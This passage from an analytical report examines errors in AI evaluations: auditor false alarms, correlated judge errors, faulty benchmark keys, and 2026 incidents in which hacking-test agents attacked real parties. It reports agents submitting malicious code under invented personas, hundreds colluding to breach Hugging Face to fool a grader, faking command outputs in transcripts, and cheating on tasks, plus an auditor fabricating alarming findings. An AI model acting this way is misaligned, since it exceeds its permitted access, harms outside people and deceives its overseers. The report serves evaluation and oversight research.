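(0.0593 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 1%,

which is correct. However, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. A team that believed the rate was 4% would conclude that 2% of the transcripts were faulty, double the truth. If it believed the rate was 6%, it would get a negative number. Estimating a rare fault this way requires a large set of clean transcripts to measure the false-alarm rate, or people to check a sample of the flags.

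Other conditions can make an auditor perform worse than chance. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model read the task description, the transcript and the result, and judged whether the agent had cheated. It missed 65% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. The model had no access to the grader's source code or to records of what the grader received. A transcript shows what an agent tried, but without the grader, a reader may not be able to tell whether the attempt affected the score. Hall and Thompson's auditors had an easier task with o3, because it wrote in its reasoning that it was changing a shared function so that the scorer would accept every submission.

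Flagging a model for cheating can also reveal a fault in the evaluation instrument. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the developers' report on a small agent model, traces most of the model's reward hacking to exploitable defects in task data and evaluation software.

Rewarding an auditor for what it finds can lead to more false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When the reward depended on how alarming the results were, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. Rewarding it for identifying a planted behaviour also failed, because it learned to state conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, and they had to include models with nothing to find to keep false alarms low.

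### When every model agrees

A team could try to remove false alarms by asking several models and keeping only the flags on which they agree. In a December 2026 preprint that makes this look promising, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, and it differed from the one in the answer key.

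EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that the key was wrong on all 63 disputed questions that people could resolve, and that the models' shared answer was right on 61. For one question, the keyed answer was that importing a Chinese-made entertainment system would reduce both US net exports and GDP, but the models correctly answered that only net exports would fall. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already caught 34 of the wrong keys, so the models' answers led Yue and Vance to 29 new ones.

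Unanimity missed many errors, though. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in the comparison, and the models unanimously opposed only 34 of them. If the MMLU-Redux reviewers had looked at all 5,406 questions, the two-reviewer formula gives an estimate of

85 × 63 / 34 ≈ 158

wrong keys. The two methods together found 114, which would leave about 44. The real number could be higher if both methods mostly caught the obvious errors.

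Agreement is much less reliable on harder material. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which eight AI-generated answers all agreed. By the official keys, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three benchmarks, and 79% on a fourth, the hardest. Some of those keys may be faulty too, since Truong and colleagues' reviewers found flawed questions in one of the same benchmarks, MedQA. But it would be rash to assume that faulty keys explain the whole 79%.

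Models make the same mistakes partly because they learn from the same texts. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models with 59 questions on which an official publication and its later correction gave different answers. When the models gave one of the two answers, it was the erroneous one 45% of the time, and on three questions all five models gave the erroneous answer. On one of these, they said a test for plastics in contact with food was optional, as in the original EU regulation, but the corrected text makes it mandatory. If a curator had copied the original into an answer key, all five models would have confirmed the mistake.

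A panel of models therefore contains fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on less than one item in the whole set.

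Correlated errors between auditors also change the earlier calculation. If a second auditor with the same error rates checked the 593 flags independently, it would keep 96 real flags and 25 false ones, so about four in five of the remaining flags would be real. If it instead repeated half of the first auditor's false alarms, it would keep about 248 false flags, and only 28% of the remaining flags would be real.

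Telling a second model to argue the other side may not help. In *Unanimously Wrong*, that instruction alone overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Retrieved documents with evidence against the answer overturned 14 to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5% of the right ones. In an audit of medical answer keys in *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 136 of 612 keys, and a second reviewer instructed to defend the published key upheld 125 of the flags. Because such an instruction may have little effect, it is unclear whether the flags were correct or the reviewer shared the auditor's errors.

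That audit included some sensible controls. Opus 5.5 didn't see other models' answers, and it chose its own answer before judging the key. It also flagged none of 60 control questions, but all 12 models in the study had answered those correctly, so this result doesn't measure how often the auditor rejects a sound key on a hard question, where a false alarm is more likely. On 94 questions that all 12 models had missed, at least eight chose the same alternative to the key, yet the flag stood in only 59.

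### The work left for people

Someone still has to judge the flags, and many can't be settled by checking facts alone. For example, whether a missing detail makes a task unfair depends on what a competent person in that field would assume and on what the test is supposed to measure. Reviewers fully agreed with Wang and colleagues' tool on only 63% of the minor issues they checked, compared with 73% of the major ones.

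People also have to look beyond the AI's summary, which missed two of the three saboteurs in Anthropic's sabotage game. METR had a related problem in August 2026 when it used AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts from an incident at OpenAI. Hall and Thompson recount METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

Transcripts that no AI flags also need some human attention. Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four kinds of fault: answers that an agent can find, broken tools, tasks that an agent can pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. The scanners found real faults in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people would have struggled to notice unaided. They missed others, and their performance varied by benchmark, fault and model. The people who labelled the final test set could see the scanners'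 output, which may have increased the agreement between their labels and the scanners.

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts a team must check before it can rule out a fault that affects at least 5% of them. They assumed that a person notices 80% of faulty transcripts and a scanner 50%. If a person reads 75 transcripts from a benchmark with a 5% fault rate, the chance of finding nothing is

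(1 − 0.05 × 0.8)⁷⁵ = 4.7%.

A scanner needs about 120 transcripts to reach the same confidence as a person reading 75, but scanning them costs far less. The scanner therefore seems better value if its misses are random, as the calculation assumes. But if it doesn't recognise a particular loophole, it will miss that loophole in all 120 transcripts, while a person who reads even a few of them might notice it.

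## What the evaluation incidents of summer 2026 show

A team with limited time can test its tasks, environment and grader before a run, or watch the run and read the transcripts. A fault caught beforehand does no damage, and fixing it once protects every later run. But nobody can foresee everything a capable agent will try, and a good monitor may catch faults that nobody thought to test for.

Three organisations faced this choice in July 2026, when each learned that AI agents in its hacking tests had acted against real people or companies. They drew different lessons. UK AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved, along with better monitoring. OpenAI's plan covers containment, monitoring, training and incident response, but does not include a check that tasks can be solved. Anthropic says that both validation before the run and live monitoring would have helped.

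### AISI's misconfigured tasks

AISI tests hacking skill on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find a protected piece of data. In late July it compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see what the models could do at their best.

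According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems on the morning of 28 July. Staff started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It had also invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

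AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures are not a reliable estimate of how often either model would take such actions, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

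The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, so the earliest may have gone unnoticed for about three days. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation, and nobody looked at the test until its security team noticed the network traffic.

In some runs, a fault in the test's prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) explains that the prompt for the harder range sometimes contained the instructions for the other range. Apart from any effect on the agents' conduct, this would have made models look weaker on the harder range than they were.

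AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models to break rules. But it warns that the misconfiguration does not fully explain what happened, because some agents behaved this way even with the correct instructions. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

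On 21 July, UK AISI described an earlier incident involving a similar fault, in which it had accidentally made a hacking test impossible. The model kept looking for a solution until it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which triggered a security alert. AISI then strengthened its security, but it announced the extra checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route only after the second incident.

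Those checks will have to include the prompt. Running a reference solution is not enough, because its result doesn't depend on the instructions. The solution could have passed on the harder range while the agents were working from the wrong text. A person or agent who sees only the prompt would be more likely to notice the mismatch, as in the blind rewrites for SWE-Bench Pro V2.

In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attacked the open-source project and draws broader lessons.

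### OpenAI's tests and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running the 898-task benchmark from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). Each task gives an agent a known flaw in real software and asks it to turn that flaw into a working attack and capture a flag. An AI judge then reads the transcript and gives credit only if the agent used the specified flaw. In the original experiments, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but got credit for only 120.

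In May, two months before the attack, the benchmark's creators published a warning that some of the flaws might be impossible to exploit and that they did not have a working solution for every task.

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through an internal store of software packages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models and datasets.

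Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so they could trick it into passing them, rather than to steal answers. They had already found a way to calculate the flags without hacking anything, but they had read the *ExploitGym* paper and expected a judge to reject flags obtained that way.

As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up the judge that the agents were trying to fool when they attacked another company. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the calculated flags.

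Impossible tasks in OpenAI's version of the test made models look weaker, while a grader that accepted any correct flag could make them look stronger. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model. If all 198 are impossible, the highest possible score within the rules is 78%. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, which would lower the maximum to between 60 and 70%. The two estimates may differ partly because, without the judge, a task can count as solved even if the agent got the flag some other way.

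The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

This is strong evidence that impossible tasks led agents to join the scheme, and OpenAI calls them a significant factor. But the unsolved tasks presumably include some that are merely very hard, and OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the longer they worked. The figures can't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of working for a long time on a hard one.

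People at OpenAI noticed signs of trouble well before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

After the agents' heavy use crashed the software store, responders discovered on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

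Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems. The software developer Simon Willison notes that when the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI's next alert, on 19 July, concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and its staff connected that activity to the attack the following day. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* repeats OpenAI's initial account, in which its security team discovered the strange activity. That is true of the July alert, but OpenAI had received another alert 22 days earlier, which staff had traced to the same benchmark and let pass.

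Monitoring raised alarms, but the people who saw them did not understand how serious they were. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the significance of the agents' messages. It now says its expanded monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but an incident that everyone has already studied is an easy test for a monitor.

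The incident also showed that reviewers can no longer assume a transcript is an accurate record of what happened. METR found that agents had faked the output of a command in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found faked outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. The two organizations may be referring to different logs or different kinds of tampering.

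OpenAI traces some of the agents' habits to similar faults in training. On 8 May, an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that required online files it could not reach, and it tried to break into the software store to get them. In another case, an agent copied the hidden reference answer and was rewarded for it. OpenAI says it tries to repair such tasks, but that the number of tasks makes it difficult to ensure every one can be solved as intended. This difficulty is the best argument for putting effort into monitoring rather than repair, though it is less persuasive for a benchmark of 898 tasks than for a huge training run.

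### Anthropic's open connection

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began a review of its own hacking tests that found three incidents. It stopped all such tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, and that the earliest dated from April and so had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

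The cause was a fault in the instrument. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. In one test, the fictional target also had the same name as a real company's website. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company, and broke into its systems in four runs.

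Models reacted differently to the same kind of fault. Claude Opus 4.7 realised in all four of those runs that the company was real, and carried on. In another test, Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it was not. An unreleased research model broke into its target, then stopped once it recognised that the target was real.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In a later assessment, it put more of the blame on the models and acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe.

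Occasional reading of transcripts would probably not have exposed the open connection. If someone had read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including even one of the six would have been

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 4%.

Ten of AISI's 122 runs went wrong, so reading 30 at random would have had about a 95% chance of turning up at least one of them. Random reading works reasonably well for common faults but poorly for rare ones. Trying to open an outside website from the test machine takes seconds and gives the same result whether internet access affects many runs or few.

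### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can also ruin a measurement without harming outsiders. On 26 June, before the Hugging Face attack, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent tool. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

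The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these is a fair measure of skill. The standard method gives no credit when a model cheats on a task it could have solved honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low, and underestimating is the riskier error in a test of dangerous capabilities. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gives the model credit for finding bugs. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

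METR published all three figures but said it considered none of them robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

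Here the evaluator itself noticed the problem before anyone could rely on a misleading number, but too late to save the measurement. METR had removed or rewritten faulty tasks in January, some because they were easy to cheat on, and five months later a new model was still finding ways to cheat on the remaining tasks.

### What a test before the run could have caught

A solvability test in the strict sense would have caught only some of these faults. Other cheap checks would have caught several more.

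| Fault | Check before the run | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's earlier impossible task | Run a known solution in the final setup | Very probably |
| AISI's wrong instructions | Have someone attempt the task from the prompt alone, in every configuration | Probably |
| OpenAI's missing judge | Submit a correct flag without an attack | Yes |
| Flags that agents could calculate | Tell a capable agent to cheat | Probably |
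| Flaws in ExploitGym that nobody can exploit | Ask experts to find a solution | Only for some tasks |
| Anthropic's open connection | Try to reach an outside site from every machine | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents getting online through an unknown software flaw | Have a capable agent attack the environment | Perhaps |
| Loopholes in METR's tasks | Tell the newest model to cheat | For some tasks |

ExploitGym shows the limits of testing for solvability. In the experiments that Wang, Schiller and colleagues published in May, the models together solved 239 of the 898 tasks, so a cautious evaluator who dropped every unsolved task would have discarded 659. OpenAI's models later reduced the number of unsolved tasks to 198, which means at least 461 of those 659 were solvable under OpenAI's lenient grading. A test of the most advanced skills needs tasks that nobody has solved yet, and no one can be sure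 in advance that all of them are fair.

For such tasks, an evaluator can give agents an honest alternative to cheating, such as asking a human for help. That option sharply reduced GPT-5's cheating in experiments by Zhong and colleagues. Nobody knows whether it would have stopped the research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent.

Clearer rules might help as well. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were off limits. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that giving its agents the prompt and agent tool that customers get could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. The prompt and the tool changed together, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the prompt.

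Watching the runs is still necessary to catch faults that appear only with a new model, and agents that misbehave in a sound test. It takes more time and money than it seems to. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of AI credits to analyse the transcripts. Even so, one of their AI assistants left a lot of data out of a draft figure, and they did not notice for some time.

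Security monitoring found these instrument errors because the agents did something dramatic, so the incidents don't show that it is a good way to find such errors in general. If an agent gives up on an impossible task, no alarm goes off and the model gets a lower score. METR's penalty on steep curves, for example, probably lasted almost a year and caused no security incident.

Evaluators should therefore start with the quick checks: testing their internet connection, trying the grader on a fake success and attempting the task from the prompt. They have little excuse for relying on a monitor to find faults that these checks could catch. After that, extra effort is better spent on watching the runs, especially when a stronger model takes the test for the first time, than on trying to prove that every difficult task has a solution.

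Impossible tasks are still useful when the evaluator knows they are impossible. Anthropic has added a deliberately misconfigured hacking task to its pre-release tests to see what a model does when it has no permitted way to succeed.

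## Independence, access and the power to correct

Some of the documented errors lasted a year or more, and others only days. Comparing them gives some idea of whether a checker's independence matters more than their access, and of what it takes to get a known error corrected.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, which keeps nearly all of them private. From 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a warning that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a new version 32 days later. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. All scores rose and the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

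The other case concerns a chart in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The caption read "Dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview had the highest score, 80.0%. *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest* points out that the title and context suggested the chart showed honesty. If so, Mythos Preview was the most honest model in the chart. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to look for problems in the document's charts, this chart was the first it flagged.

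In the table, time to correction runs from the first known report of an error until the result was corrected or withdrawn, unless the entry gives another starting point.

| Error | Who noticed first | Access needed | Time to correction | How it made models look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: tests rejected good patches | Unclear, but outsiders had reported faults before OpenAI's audit | Public tasks and tests | 18 months from release until OpenAI dropped it | Weaker |
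| SWE-Bench Pro: strict and lenient tests | An outside writer | Public tasks and tests | 4½ months to OpenAI's retraction, over 7 to a repaired version | Both |
| SWE-Bench Pro: solutions left in project history | Datacurve, at least publicly | Public environments | About a month until Artificial Analysis dropped the test | Stronger |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: tasks that good work could not pass | Users, in many cases | Public tasks | 6 months from release | Weaker |
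| CORE-Bench: grader rejected right answers | A researcher at Anthropic | Public benchmark and new test runs | Days | Weaker |
| Mythos Preview: apparently reversed chart label | A reader | Published PDF | Unknown | Less honest |
| Anthropic's staff survey: missing answer counted as a no | METR | Private questionnaire | Uncorrected after a month | Weaker |
| FrontierMath: faulty problems | Epoch AI | Private problems and answers | 32 days from the public warning | Weaker |
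| METR's penalty on steep curves | METR | Public analysis code | Probably almost a year from first use | Stronger, for the best models |
| METR's confusing or badly scored tasks | METR | Mostly private tasks | Up to 10 months from the first estimates | Both |
| AISI: model B4's refusals | AISI's measurement team | Private transcripts | No corrected score published | Weaker |
| CAISI: loopholes and answers within agents' reach | CAISI | Private transcripts | No corrected scores published | Stronger |
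| AISI: wrong instructions in a hacking test | AISI staff, after a security alert | Network logs and private transcripts | Runs stopped within an hour of the alert | Weaker |
| GPT-6 Astra: misconfigured health benchmarks | Apparently OpenAI | Internal set-up | 19 days from publication | Not disclosed |

### Independence or access

Outsiders seem to have found six of the 14 errors using only public material. In another six, the evidence was private and the organisation's own staff found the error. That split proves little, because outsiders had no access to the private evidence.

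The remaining two cases are more informative because outsiders missed one problem and insiders missed the other. Outsiders who refitted METR's data missed the penalty in its public code, and METR itself reported it. Anthropic missed the miscounted survey answer in its own private files, and METR found it soon after getting the questionnaire.

Access does not ensure that anyone checks. Anthropic held the transcripts of its hacking tests for about three months before it looked for break-ins. OpenAI and Scale AI both had SWE-Bench Pro's tests before an outside writer criticised the tests. The companies could have looked but apparently had no pressing reason to.

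Independence is supposed to supply that reason, but a stake in the result can also make someone a better checker if the error hurts them. Some of the outsiders who found errors had a stake. Nicholas Carlini worked for the company whose model gained from the CORE-Bench correction, and Datacurve had a competing benchmark to promote, but both were right about the fault.

On this evidence, access matters more than independence for finding errors, because it limits what a checker can find, except when the error favours the organisation under review. The survey error did favour Anthropic, because counting a missing answer as a no made the model look less able to automate research. To catch it, a reviewer needed access to the private questionnaire and enough independence from Anthropic to be motivated to look for such mistakes.

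Outsiders can sometimes see the effects of a fault without being able to diagnose it. The programmer who rejected the malicious code in AISI's incident recognised an attack, but could not have known that it came from an evaluation or that the evaluation's prompts were faulty.

Partial access can still be useful. CAISI suggests that evaluators who want to keep a test private could publish transcripts for a representative subset of the tasks. If they can't do that, they could still describe their settings and how they reviewed the transcripts.

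FrontierMath shows roughly how much a small subset could reveal. Epoch AI has made 12 problems public. If these had been a typical sample of the original set, about five would have had errors. Someone who found those five could use the Wilson formula to infer that between 19% and 68% of the whole set was faulty. That range is wide, but even 19% would be alarming. However, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and Epoch AI may have chosen the public ones with extra care. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, was in a better position to check.

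### Errors in both directions

Seven of the errors made models look weaker, three made them look stronger, and two did both. This split may reflect where people look for errors more than which errors exist.

An auditor who starts from the tasks a model failed will find where graders are too strict but not where they are too lenient, because a lenient grader's mistakes are recorded as passes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from failed tasks, and both kinds of faulty test it named, "narrow" and "wide", reject good work.

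METR's study of whether maintainers would accept patches has the opposite gap, because it concentrated on patches that had passed the same benchmark's tests. It found that maintainers would reject about half of them. Both results can be correct, but neither shows whether the benchmark's scores are too high or too low overall.

Auditors have a good practical reason to start with failures. Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 tasks, and the grader is wrong about five of the ten failures and five of the 90 passes. An auditor will find a mistake in half the failures but only one in 18 passes, so someone with a day to spare will sensibly read the failures. The auditor doesn't have to read all the passes, however. A random sample of 30 would have an 88% chance of including at least one of the five mistakes, which is enough to show that the grader errs in both directions.

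*New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (ProPakistani, 2026) describes how Datacurve compared the graders of SWE-Bench Pro with those of its own benchmark, DeepSWE. Datacurve took 30 random tasks from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and asked a language model to judge whether each patch solved the task. SWE-Bench Pro's graders accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

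Those two figures add up to 32.5%, and VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that about a third of all the verdicts were wrong. The percentages therefore seem to be shares of all attempts. If so, a set of models that truly solved 60% of the tasks would score

60 − 24 + 8.5 = 44.5%.

An auditor who corrected only the unfair failures would raise the score to 68.5%. The audit would look like a complete success, but the benchmark would go from understating the models' performance by 15.5 points to overstating it by 8.5.

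There is some reason to doubt the exact numbers. All the attempts come from 30 tasks, so a few bad tasks could account for much of the total. Any mistake by the judge also counts as a mistake by the grader. And Datacurve, which had an incentive to make its own benchmark look better, reported rates of only 0.3% and 1.1% for it. But drawing tasks at random and checking passes as well as failures is the right design, regardless of who runs the audit.

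METR's correction of its penalty is the best evidence that evaluators also fix errors that make models look strong. The correction lowered the figures METR is best known for, the 50% time horizons of the strongest models, though it generally raised the 80% horizons, which get less attention. Alexander Barry then looked for other problems, reasoning that one clear mistake made others more likely. Most of the alternative methods Barry tried would have lowered recent 50% horizons further, and METR published that result too.

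About a month before that correction, METR had raised its top estimate. With the new tasks and software described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* also notes that the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which made progress look faster.

METR's routine helps explain why it finds both unfair failures and unfair passes. Before the main runs, METR tries each model on a small set of tasks and fixes problems that make the model fail unfairly. Afterwards it checks whether the model had a large enough budget, which would catch any remaining unfair failures. It also searches for cheating, which would catch unfair passes. Several people review the flagged runs before METR decides the final scores.

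METR doesn't sell models, so it has little to lose from a lower score. A company that does has more to lose, but OpenAI disclosed an error that made its own model look better. It first saw signs of contamination in SWE-bench Verified when its model passed tasks it considered almost impossible. Looking for such passes is an easy way to find inflated scores, because the auditor already knows which tasks are unfair.

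OpenAI's changes to the launch figures for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% within three hours, then back to 4.2% by the next evening. An Anthropic model's score on a mathematics benchmark went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. The first change to each figure favoured Astra, but OpenAI also raised two Anthropic models' scores on a health benchmark. The company said it was correcting the figures to give its best estimate of each model's performance. The pattern is consistent with either a rushed launch or people checking the unflattering numbers first.

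### From a finding to a correction

The outside critique of SWE-Bench Pro appeared 134 days before OpenAI retracted its recommendation of the benchmark. The critic could publish examples but had no power over the benchmark or OpenAI's advice. Another person audited the whole benchmark, judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and reported this in Scale AI's public repository, but says nobody replied.

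Scale AI was nevertheless fixing smaller faults. According to the benchmark's public page, which Deng and colleagues maintain, they removed some outdated tests on 9 February 2026, including tests that required the year to be 2025. Those tests presumably began failing correct solutions on 1 January, so this repair took less than six weeks. Deleting an outdated test is quick, but acting on the critique meant reviewing hundreds of tasks, and someone had to decide that the benchmark was worth the money.

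Owners look much faster in the table partly because the time for an outside critique is counted from when the critic publishes, while an owner can work in private for months before announcing anything. Epoch AI released a corrected FrontierMath 32 days after its warning, but its review had already covered the problems when it posted the warning. The team behind CORE-Bench took a few days. The owner's real advantage is that it can change the official copy without persuading anyone.

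OpenAI didn't own SWE-Bench Pro, but it could withdraw its recommendation of the benchmark. It was reasonable not to do so on the strength of one person's audit with a language model. OpenAI could still have warned readers that someone had found serious faults and that it was investigating. Epoch AI posted such a warning when it only believed that most of its flags were valid. A one-sentence warning would have reached people who were choosing a benchmark during those four and a half months.

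Users can also act on what they control. Artificial Analysis could remove SWE-Bench Pro from its index without asking Scale AI. When a project accepts outside fixes, critics also have some of the owner's power to correct it. The Center for AI Safety found faults in Harbor, the software it used to run the benchmark, and contributed fixes to the project that other users could benefit from.

### Authority to withhold or withdraw a result

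An error is easiest to correct before publication, provided someone can keep a doubtful score out of the table. At OpenAI, different research teams calculate the scores and report them to a central team for publication, according to Forlini. The central team is well placed to stop a doubtful score, but OpenAI has not said whether that team may refuse one.

METR's stated policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR has a figure "we can stand behind". METR doesn't say who decides. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without estimates. Limited staff time may be the only reason, so the missing estimates aren't evidence that METR withheld a faulty result.

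None of these published procedures clearly gives a named person authority over a single test score, though companies may assign it in internal rules or elsewhere in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's scaling policy comes closest. The company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and they could presumably reject one that rests on a broken test, but their decision concerns the whole assessment and what to do with the model.

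The argument for giving one person that authority is that leaving one cell of a launch table blank is far less disruptive than delaying the launch. Someone who can withhold a number but not delay the launch will therefore face less pressure to let a doubtful number through. At the Astra launch, that person could have left out the hallucination rate until the teams agreed on it, and readers would not have seen it halve and then double.

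A person who can withhold test results could call a test broken because its result is embarrassing. The company should say when it withholds a result and explain why. If the test measures dangerous skills, the company should also make its safety decision as if the model had crossed the threshold. Otherwise, it could avoid the safeguards by withholding the result.

### Correction logs

METR, Epoch AI, Scale AI and the maintainers of Terminal-Bench all publish dated records of changes to their tests or results, but some records are more informative than others. In its entry for 3 March 2026, METR says only that it corrected a regularization mistake affecting its measurements, though it later explained the size and cause. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI reports how many problems were corrected and how many were removed, and keeps the old version available.

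A log is most useful when readers can tell from it whether an old score is still reliable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* provides this information for the organization's own runs of that benchmark. On 6 March 2026, for example, Epoch AI changed how it gives tools to some OpenAI models, raised the version number to 2.0.3, and noted that it did not expect existing scores to change.

OpenAI's system card for Astra has a dated log, but the changes to the launch announcement became known because the Internet Archive had saved copies of the page. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often change in the last hours before a launch. Chen wants companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a number.

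That would have helped with the hallucination rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, pointed out that the system card doesn't state how many items the test contains. With 500 items, sampling error alone would be about 1.8 points either way on a rate of 4.2%, so a second run could easily give a noticeably different figure. With 5,000 items it would be about 0.6 points, and a fall to 2% would almost certainly mean that the test or the model had changed.

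Few entries record who noticed the error. Anyone trying to learn which kinds of checker are effective needs that information.

### What the table leaves out

The table contains only published errors, which makes open organisations look worse than secretive ones. An evaluator that makes ten errors and publishes nine gets nearly twice as many rows as one that makes 50 and publishes five. METR and AISI appear often partly because they write about their mistakes. A company that never appears may have excellent tests or may never have checked them.

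The first person to report an error publicly may not have been the first to notice it. The table also omits faults that internal reviewers caught before release, even though catching them then is the best outcome. It therefore probably understates how useful curators and internal auditors are.

These organisations also don't report how many errors each kind of checker missed. Six errors found by outsiders could be the work of a few careful readers or of thousands of users, most of whom noticed nothing. Without knowing how many people looked and how many hours they spent, we can't tell from the table which arrangement finds the most errors for the same effort.

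### A trial with equal time

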